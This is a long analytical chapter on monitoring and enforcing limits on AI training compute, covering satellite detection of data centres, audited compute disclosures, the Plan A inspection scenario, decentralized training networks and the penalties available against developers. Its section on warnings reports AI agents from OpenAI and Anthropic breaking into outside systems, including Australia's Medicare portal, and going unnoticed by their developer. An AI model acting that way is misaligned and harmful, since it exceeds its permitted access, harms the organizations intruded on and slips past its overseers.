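Nobody can stop a dangerous training run in time without knowing about it. In the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied, users monitored one another or relied on guards who answered to them. Cox and colleagues found this arrangement strongly linked with success. For AI data centres, the monitors could be rival developers, rival governments, an international agency, hired auditors or a company's own staff. What any of them could achieve depends first on how much of a training run they can observe.

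### What shows from outside

A farmer in Valencia could see his neighbour's irrigation gate, and large AI computing is nearly as conspicuous, at least for now. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked how small a facility could get before the checks stopped working. New chips are easiest to count at the factory. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, and just three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore follow every new chip to a registered data centre.

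Chips already sold are harder to follow. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a catalogue of data centres built first from news and satellite images, then from permits and company disclosures. The catalogue covers only 15% of the chips, though it concentrates on very large sites and uses mostly public sources.

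Large sites are easy to recognize mainly because they need so much cooling. The researcher Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need to repeat Grok 4's training run with all its chips running at full speed.

| H100 chips | Power | What an observer could notice | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
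|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant far too big for the building | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | The same coolers that hospitals and hotels use | 16 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a shipping container | 160 years |

A hidden site that could pass for a hotel would take well over a decade to break a limit set near the size of today's largest training runs. That time will shrink as better methods and chips, and training spread over many sites, let smaller sites do the same work. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other checks do. Even today, they can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it. But their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be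 able to do better.

### What a building does not show

A data center's cooling towers don't show what its chips are computing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast AI with chemical weapons: sarin has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A site's computing capacity is also uncertain from the air. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's estimates from cooling equipment can vary by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. To find out what the chips are doing, monitors need records or equipment from inside the site, and most proposals combine several methods.

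The simplest method is a declared inventory. Each owner lists its chips and their locations, and the monitors compare the list with factory and sales records and visit some of the sites to count the chips. An inventory doesn't show how anyone uses the chips, but the other checks depend on it, because even a perfect audit of the known sites is of little use if there is another site the monitors don't know about.

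Audited logs can show how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would confirm that each company is using its visible compute as claimed and has no hidden compute. Lifland thinks, with medium confidence, that nearly every proposal to slow AI needs such disclosures, unless it simply switches the chips off. For example, if a rule requires a company to wait before using a new model internally, nobody can check compliance without knowing what all the company's chips are running.

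Disclosures would also allow a ceiling on research compute. Lifland argues that if a rule only delays large training runs, researchers will keep improving their methods in the meantime, and progress will jump when someone approves a run. Limiting research compute would slow those improvements too.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a procedure in which a company logs every job, with the chip-hours it took, who ran it and the code, data or model involved. The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that could make AI more capable and those that couldn't. Work that helps both capability and safety counts as capability work. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies an auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects it classed as non-capability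 work, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one.

If a tenth of the compute in the harmless category were wrongly labelled, a draw of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only a hundredth were, a single draw would include none about three times in four, but a year of fortnightly draws would almost certainly include at least one. Somebody would still have to recognize from the project's description that it was mislabelled.

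Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies want to evade it. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. This figure is an estimate by the scheme's designers and does not come from a trial. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a developer that reports using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. That error is too large for a precise cap, but the scheme could still distinguish 20% from 66%.

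The company still produces the logs itself, so a monitor tests them by recomputation. As data enter and leave a cluster, a device records a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later the monitor picks a few jobs at random, runs them again from the same inputs and compares the codes. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a design in which a computer in a secure environment does this checking. The computer can also examine the samples for forbidden content, but it releases only a signed message on whether they complied with the treaty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the earlier step of recording the traffic when the two sides have no chip they both trust.

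Sampling reduces the number of jobs that must be recomputed. If 1% of the records are false, checking 1,000 randomly chosen jobs will find at least one false record more than 99.9% of the time, whether the cluster ran a million jobs or a billion. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 10%. Recomputing a sample is much better at catching regular cheating than a single forbidden job. But a large training run consists of many steps, so most of its traces would have to escape the sample for the run to stay hidden.

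Monitors could also check that chips run only approved models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives example rules under which developers would register a hash of each model with an independent body, which would not see the model itself. Nobody could use a model, even inside the company, until it was on the approved list. A cruder check is possible because chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering questions. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on the connections between chips distinguished the two activities. Another group, Amodo, built a prototype limiter in 2026.

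### Tools built for watching customers

Much of this technology exists in some form. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference, the running of finished models. Major providers, which have to measure their customers' use to bill them, already had commercial technology for 15 of these mechanisms. Sealed hardware that certifies which model produced an answer was two to three years away, mainly because the providers had not built it into their services. Mathematical proofs of the same thing were five to ten years away.

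Ansari then rated each mechanism against different opponents and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Most of the 15 mechanisms let a provider monitor its customers, and a provider's own measurements are poor evidence against the provider. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. The ratings also don't cover training, which may be easier to check because it needs so many chips in one place.

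The American think tank IFP recommends that government and industry build hardware test beds and a fully verifiable data centre, which presumably does not exist yet. AI Frontiers argues that monitoring can begin without one. Inspectors from the United States and China could work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, code and job logs. They could also question employees and examine the hardware. This could start soon because the companies already keep most of these records, but the inspectors would see nearly everything.

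### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for mutual monitoring is Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is much more specific than the Plan A in the quarrel between Alexander and Buterin. The project's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act in the late 2020s to prevent AI from rapidly building ever better AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

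The plan has no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and be able to verify what the others were doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The agreement would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

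Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, explains its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first tell the few chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check compliance. Next they locate existing chips, using sales records and the size of the largest sites. They move these chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Companies continue to train and sell AI there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend up to a decade using those systems to work on alignment.

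Kokotajlo wants AI research to be almost completely open. Companies would publish how they train their models so that outsiders could spot unsafe practices, but customers' conversations with AI would remain private. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began, possibly using hardware that lets a rival halt the chips. This would prevent anyone from restarting the race with far more compute than before.

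Rodriguez and Cox give the main estimates:

- About 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.
- The initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.
- Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a site costing $10 billion.
- The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

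Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Alexander says the two countries could track down 98.5% of the chips and that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

The remaining 1.5% could be a serious gap. Alexander reports the project's calculation that a country that hid that share, and used it for the most dangerous AI it could build, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the same percentage is more computing power in a country with more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that attribute about 1.1 million chips to China. If each were as fast as an H100, 1.5% of them would need nearly a year at full speed to repeat Grok 4's training run. If American companies owned 15 million such chips, 1.5% of them could do it in less than a month. A Chinese negotiator could therefore reasonably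 ask for a tighter guarantee than an American negotiator could.

The scheme would also work only for a limited time. Alexander writes that once people can train a dangerous AI on hardware like a university's, agreements between parties who distrust each other become impossible, because anyone might have a few such machines. He hopes to be finished before then. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might soon discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that Plan A would let them publish it. Another replied that the plan does try to slow such progress. Openness helps outsiders check on developers, but it would also make it easier for a hidden project to keep up with them.

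Politics may be a bigger obstacle than hidden chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman also asks who would inspect sites with military links. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it explains in great detail how to make compute visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. In Ostrom's terms, the plan is strong on the fourth principle, monitoring, and weak on the third, which lets users help change the rules.

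The parties would also have to negotiate how much uncertainty to accept. War on the Rocks recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

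### Who should do the inspecting

Plan A relies on rivals to inspect each other. The main alternatives are an international inspectorate and auditors whom the developers pay.

| | International inspectorate | Reciprocal inspection by rivals | Auditors paid by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | No stake in the race, but depends on governments for money and access | Strong motive to catch the other side, weaker where both want an exemption | Weak if the company chooses its auditor |
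| **Secrecy** | Secrets go to a neutral body that might leak | Secrets go straight to a competitor | Secrets stay with a contractor |
| **Accountability to those at risk** | Indirect, through member governments | Mostly to the inspecting governments | Mostly to the client, unless the law adds duties |

Reciprocal inspection is the closest to Valencia's system, in which each farmer watched the one whose theft would leave him short of water. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles offers a good precedent. Under it, thirty American inspectors at a time lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But those inspectors could work at the gate, whereas AI inspectors would need to see the work done inside. AI Frontiers answers that states can already steal most of what AI companies know. Even if that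 is true, a government that tolerates some spying may still refuse to give its rival complete and regular access to that knowledge.

Rivals also do a poor job of protecting everyone else's interests. The United States and China contain only about a fifth of the world's people, and under Plan A the other countries would be, in Alexander's words, "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". If both powers wanted to exempt their armed forces, neither would have much reason to object. Plan A therefore does badly on one condition of a decentralist-compatible limit, which is that the people affected by the limit share in making it.

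Reciprocal inspection becomes unmanageable as the number of parties grows. Two countries need two teams of inspectors, but a hundred countries that all inspected one another would need 9,900. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties and found that 95% of the bilateral ones used the parties' own inspectors, while 47% of the multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution. For AI, they propose a new agency that would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and visit sites when something looked wrong. Some visits would be automatic, because states have tended not to demand an inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally.

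An agency like this that only inspected and reported would be no more a central authority than the West Basin's watermaster was. The workload also looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already covers more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. Recruitment would be harder, because international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. Two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year. That is little compared with the price of Plan A's hardware, but governments might find the salaries hard to defend.

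Auditors paid by developers could start soonest and would expose the fewest secrets, but a company might hire whoever asks the fewest questions. In many of the villages Ostrom studied, users also paid the guards, but they hired them together, so no farmer alone chose who watched his gate. Developers could similarly pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Dean and Larsen would rely on liability for false reports, at first through the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures or regulation. This might work for companies, but auditors hired by companies would have no access to a government's own project.

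Employees could fill some of the gaps under any arrangement governments chose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. An engineer who can see the work and shares the danger is probably AI's closest equivalent to a villager watching a shared irrigation canal. But an engineer who reports a violation risks losing a career, a risk villagers seldom faced when they reported stolen water.

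If developers published audited disclosures every two weeks, people outside the companies and governments could at least see how much of each company's compute was going into making AI more capable, as the West Basin's pumpers saw one another's figures. People in countries with no inspectors of their own could see this too.

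## Self-government in networks that train AI on scattered computers

Most of these checks depend on large training runs taking place in large buildings. Decentralized training could undermine them by spreading the training of one model over internet-connected computers at many sites, often with different owners. It also creates groups a little like Ostrom's irrigators, because the members own their equipment separately and already enforce some rules on one another without government help.

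Large companies also spread training runs over several of their own data centres, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out. Inspectors could treat those sites much like a single data centre because they are big and have one owner, but a network of computers owned by strangers is harder to inspect.

### How strangers train one model

In a data centre, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group uses its own batch of data to work out how the model's weights should change, and the groups average their changes before the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a typical home connection would need eight days to exchange these changes once for a model with 671 billion weights. A full training run has about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years at that speed.

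The networks therefore communicate much less. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps, then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. It carried most of what it had left out into later rounds. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify the weight. Sending 14 bits for one weight in 64, instead of 32 bits for every weight, cuts the traffic by a factor of 146. Sharing only once every 30 steps cuts it to less than 1/4,000 of the original.

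These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training on eight sites instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Another method divides the model itself, so each computer holds only part of it and can be much smaller. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which the start-up Pluralis used this method. Over 40 days, 330 contributed computers, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. The run also relied on a few computers that the operators provided.

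### How far the networks have come

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, which allows a rough comparison of the public runs. The table includes Marin, an open project training on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Its model uses only 23 billion of its weights for any one token.

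| Run | Who supplied the chips | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone who wished to join | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3×10<sup>22</sup> |
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the right hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5×10<sup>23</sup> |
| Marin | A foundation | 535 billion, 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> |
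| Grok 4 | One company | – | – | 5×10<sup>26</sup> |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B, which finished training in March 2026, the largest run of its kind. Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computation.

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers' runs. If both trends held, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days at its peak speed. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could train a model larger than Grok 4. By mid-2025, the most prominent decentralized training start-ups had raised around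 $145 million.

Investors in these networks are more optimistic. Brukhman (2026), whose firm CoinFund invests in such projects, writes in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that independent contributors are training "frontier-scale models" and closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The growth figures partly support the claim about speed, but a training run a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's is not frontier-scale.

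TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that in April 2026 Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, the cryptocurrency network that hosted Covenant-72B, promised to train a model with a trillion weights. The model that came out in August had 8.6 billion, but it was still an advance. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that it averaged 62% across 11 tests, against 58% for the much larger Covenant-72B.

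A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be about 200 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, so it would not restrict these networks today. Nobody has yet seen whether their members would stop at a limit they were about to reach.

### Three communities compared

In "AI Governance in Motion", the researcher Luis Lozano Paredes studied three communities that build or share AI, using Ostrom's principles and the architect Christopher Alexander's idea that a good design fits its context. He summarized the study in *Governing the Ungovernable* (The Reflexive Machine, 2025).

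The paper describes Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, as a community whose rules are part of its software. Programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single computer can rewrite, apply the rules and check members' work. Members make decisions by voting, and those with more tokens have more votes. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce powerful models that companies kept closed. It had no formal membership or constitution, and relied on shared norms and on doing its research in public, where anyone could point out a mistake. Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing models, sets content policies, while users moderate discussions and help document the models.

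Lozano Paredes concludes that private, decentralized governance can complement or even replace state regulation of AI. His cases support the first claim better than the second. All three communities have organized willing contributors, but none of the achievements he describes is a refusal to build something. EleutherAI's openness, for example, helped spread abilities that another developer had held back. He also studies only communities that worked, so he can't show which rules made them succeed.

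Prime Intellect may also be less of a community than the study implies. *Prime Intellect's case for decentralized AI*, by defi-kai, describes shared ownership as something the company is still building, with money from venture capitalists. Prime Intellect trained its later model INTELLECT-3 centrally. In October 2026, Thomas, Müller and Karten described in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* how more than 2,000 AI agents had rewritten the company's coding tool, a project that did not need a community of chip owners.

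Hugging Face has restrained its users at least once. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. But the company made that decision rather than its users, and it acted after the model was trained and other people had copies.

The study rests on a broader argument that AI is a "hyperobject", something so large and spread out that nobody can see all of it. *Governing Hyperobjects* concludes that ordinary regulation won't work and that people should turn to decentralized rule-making of the kind Ostrom described. The premise is plausible for AI as a whole, including every model, data set and user, but a limit on compute has a much narrower target. A regulator can count the chips in a data centre without understanding all of AI. Lozano Paredes is less confident than his conclusion suggests, and says he doesn't know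 whether people can govern a hyperobject at all.

### Rules that catch lazy members

A network that pays strangers in tokens has to expect some of them to cheat. INTELLECT-1 dealt with this by admitting only approved contributors. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, although each peer was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* misleadingly describes this equipment as "commodity GPUs". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark counted about 20 peers (*ImportAI 449*, 2026), while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026) puts the number at roughly 70. Both counts are small, and both may be right, since peers came and went.

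Software called Gauntlet checked the peers' work. In each round, a validator applied some of the proposed changes to the model and measured whether the model predicted text better. The validator also assigned each peer its own data. If a peer's changes helped more with other data than with its assigned data, the peer had probably copied someone else's work, and it received a negative score. Only the best contributions went into the model. This is close to Ostrom's fourth principle, monitoring, and does not require anyone to trust the peers.

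Some blockchains also require members to lock up tokens as a deposit, part of which they lose if the software can prove that they cheated. Ethereum protects its shared record this way. The fine for a lone offender is small, but it grows if many members offend at about the same time, which could mean a coordinated attack. Ethereum also expels offenders at once, whereas Castellón's irrigators fined thieves but let them remain members.

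These rules make members contribute honestly to a run. Refusing a dangerous run is a different task, and the rules do little for it.

| Rule | Honest contribution | Refusing a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| Approved members only | Keeps out likely cheats | Helps only if whoever approves members also judges the run |
| Scoring of work | Rewards useful work and rejects fakes | Doesn't help, because dangerous work can score well |
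| Forfeited deposits | Punish cheating that software can prove | Help only if software can recognize a forbidden run |
| Token votes | Can set the rules above | Can impose a limit, if the voters want one |

Törbel's cattle owners had to help repair the paths and limit how many cows they grazed. The training networks also expect members to contribute work, but they have no equivalent of the limit on cows. Gauntlet penalizes peers that do too little and pays the most to those that most improve the model.

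The network that trained Covenant-72B kept slightly more peers active than it needed, so that it could quickly replace any that dropped out. This protects the run when a computer fails, but it works equally well when a peer leaves because its operator thinks the model is becoming dangerous.

A cap on compute would be easier to automate than a judgment about danger. Each accepted contribution to Covenant-72B represented 30 training steps of about 390,000 tokens each, or roughly 5×10<sup>18</sup> operations. The software could count contributions and stop the run at an agreed total without an inspector, as long as the peers kept using that software.

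Even this would fail on Teutonic, the project that replaced Covenant's on Bittensor. Teutonic holds a contest in which members, called miners, train improved versions of the current best model, the "king", however they like. Software compares each challenger with the king on the same passages of text. If the challenger predicts them clearly better, it becomes the new king and its miner collects the rewards. Dendrite Holdings reports 2,163 duels and 203 new kings in 70 days. The rules don't require miners to report what data or hardware they used, or for how long, so the software has no computing total to cap. The rules also don't include a test for danger, and the published model has no documented safety training.

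### Who really decides

Members could vote for better rules. In a 2021 article on blockchains and Ostrom's principles, David Rozas and colleagues argued that blockchains could help communities write down their rules, enforce them automatically and keep a record that everyone can inspect. Tokens could also stand for rights, such as the right to vote. But they warned against leaving governance to the software and ignoring a community's social practices. For example, a program can record that a farmer sent somebody to clean the canal, but people still have to decide whether sending a child meets the farmer's obligation.

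When votes are allotted by token, a few people tend to hold most of them. In 2022 the research company Chainalysis studied ten large organizations governed by token votes and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Many holders also take little part. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* estimates that people had committed only about 20% of the network's circulating tokens to its subnets, the separate projects that make up Bittensor. This measures investment more than voting, but it suggests that most of the money was not backing any particular project.

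Bittensor also shows how little a vote may matter, since three people hold the keys needed to upgrade the network. In April 2026 Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, announced that the company was leaving and accused Steeves of controlling the other two key-holders. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claims that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's projects, taken away its power to moderate its own channels and sold tokens to put pressure on it. Steeves denied having any special power to suspend payments. He said he had sold less than 1% of his investment in the projects and had only stopped Dare from deleting criticism.

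Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, but the quarrel showed that Bittensor lacked an accepted forum for settling it, which Ostrom's sixth principle calls for. The two men argued on social media while the price of the network's token fell by 15% in two hours. A plan to let token holders elect the managers of each project had existed for a year, but Bittensor had postponed it.

### Leaving with a copy

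Dare sold about $10 million in tokens and said that Covenant AI would carry on elsewhere. Four days later, Steeves had a new project training in its place, although Dare still held the key that marked him as the old project's owner. The quarrel was about power and money, not safety, but neither man could have used the network to stop the other from training a dangerous model.

Leaving is easy partly because the software is free to copy. Copying a network's software, and sometimes its records, to start a rival is called forking. Covenant AI also published its model at several stages of training, under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

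Suppose 100 equal peers are halfway through such a run, and 70 of them vote to stop. The other 30 can take the latest copy and continue. If the second half would have taken all the peers 100 days, the dissenters need about 333, or less if they recruit, so the vote delays the run by less than eight months. A deposit wouldn't hold them either if they could withdraw it before leaving. Their ability to leave with a copy defeats Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, in a way the villages she studied never faced, since a herder who quit Törbel's association could not take a copy of the pasture with him.

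Decentralists have good reason to value the freedom to fork. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blogging network run by token votes, and used the company's tokens and those held by friendly exchanges to take control of the network. Many users then forked Steem, copying its software and records but leaving out Sun's tokens, and opened a rival called Hive. This freed them from a controller they could not outvote. But software can't detect why people fork, so they can also use this freedom to escape a safety rule.

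### What is harder to copy

A defender of these networks can reply that software is the cheap part. Dissenters also need chips, money and people who trust them.

The point about chips is weak at today's scale, because twenty peers with eight chips each have only 160 in total, which a small company could rent. It is much stronger near the frontier. If a network gathered enough chips for a run like Grok 4's, a group that left with a tenth of them would need ten times as long to do the same run, and would have trouble hiding its search for more chips. So leaving is easiest when runs are small and least likely to be dangerous, at least until better methods make small runs dangerous too.

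A network has some financial hold over its members. After Dare left, Steeves proposed that control of a project should depend on how many tokens its team had locked up for the long term. Investors would then see a departure coming and could move their support to another team. The locked tokens resemble the Swiss herder's stake in next summer's grazing, and they might discourage a sudden exit. But investors who expect a forbidden model to be very profitable may follow the people who leave. FalconX also reports a worry that start-ups will use Bittensor's payments to build a product and then leave.

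Reputation helps enforce rules where members are known, because a company that has broken one network's rules may struggle to join another. A peer known only by a string of characters can return under a new string.

The most promising obstacle to exit is technical. *Agora* notes that when a network splits a model among its members, no member ever holds the complete weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps altering the pieces so that parts copied at different times don't fit together. A member who rejected a limit could still leave, but would have to train a new model from scratch. The remaining members could also withdraw a model that proved dangerous, as a company can withdraw a closed model.

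That would give a training network something like the shared pasture it now lacks. But it would protect a bad majority as effectively as a good one, and users in the same position as Steem's users could no longer leave with what they had built and start again.

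## Who could punish an AI developer, and how severely

A training network can do little to punish a large company that doesn't need its tokens, so someone else would have to punish it for exceeding an AI limit. In the villages Ostrom studied, penalties started small because most first offenders were worth keeping in the community. At the end of 2026, an AI developer could face anything from a private letter to a ban on buying chips. The table lists these penalties roughly in order of severity.

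| Penalty | Who could impose it | Under what rule | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | EU's AI Office | AI Act | Requests for information since August 2026 |
| Publication | Researchers, journalists, governments | Usually none needed | Frequent |
| Loss of customers or insurance | Buyers and insurers | Ordinary contracts | Little sign of it against leading developers |
| Fines | European Commission, California's attorney general | AI Act, SB 53 | No public record of any |
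| Damages | Courts | State law | A case against OpenAI began in 2026 |
| Loss of a market or licence | European Commission, national regulators | AI Act, privacy law | Italy kept ChatGPT out for a month in 2023 |
| Refusal of cloud service | Cloud companies | Their contracts | Against other kinds of customer |
| Refusal of chips | The United States and its allies, a few suppliers | Export law | Against Chinese companies |
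| Measures between states | Any state, the UN Security Council | Trade law, UN Charter | None for breaking an AI limit |

No government or treaty yet caps the compute a company may use for dangerous training. Existing penalties are for other offences, such as failing to report an accident, and enforcing a future limit would require using them.

### Warnings, publicity and insurance

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links requests to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and to another that summer, in which an Anthropic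 model got into the systems of three outside organizations. The Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, presumably because the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and the OpenAI incident began in a test. A limit on dangerous training would face the same difficulty, since the danger could arise before the company offers anything for sale.

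A warning also depends on somebody noticing the offence. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June and that OpenAI learned of this in August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had also got into websites of two US agencies until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions.

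Publicity may have had some effect on OpenAI, which halted the rollout of a new model in late September over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to be very confident about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI might have stopped anyway, because the model had done badly in the company's own tests.

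Insurers could in principle punish a developer that broke a limit by refusing to cover it. This would matter most to small companies, since the largest can pay many claims themselves. Some insurers have sought to exclude AI risks from their policies altogether, but a blanket exclusion gives developers no reason to comply, because it applies whether or not they keep to the limit.

### What the fines amount to

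Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). No other single body has as complete a series of penalties, from questioning a developer to ordering a model's withdrawal. However, the evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

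California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report certain serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. This is a small example of nested enforcement, because the company writes the framework and the state enforces it. But the company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

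New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to Ostrom's graduated sanctions because its maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A federal bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

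The next table shows how long a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would take to earn the maximum fine for one violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 a day | 3 minutes for each day |
| EU's AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

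In the earlier example, deterring a developer from a forbidden training run worth $300 billion required a penalty of $500 billion. The largest of these fines is less than a three-hundredth of that. These fines might still be enough to make a company file a report that costs little to write.

Exclusion from a market could hurt more than a fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of this developer's revenue, losing that market would cost it $10 billion a year. Such pressure can work. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information and age checks. But those changes were cheap, and the ban did not affect OpenAI's training of models. An EU order to withdraw a model would likewise not stop a developer from training models at a data centre in Texas.

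Neither the EU nor the United States issues licences to train AI models, so regulators there cannot punish a developer by revoking one. China requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public, but this controls release, not training.

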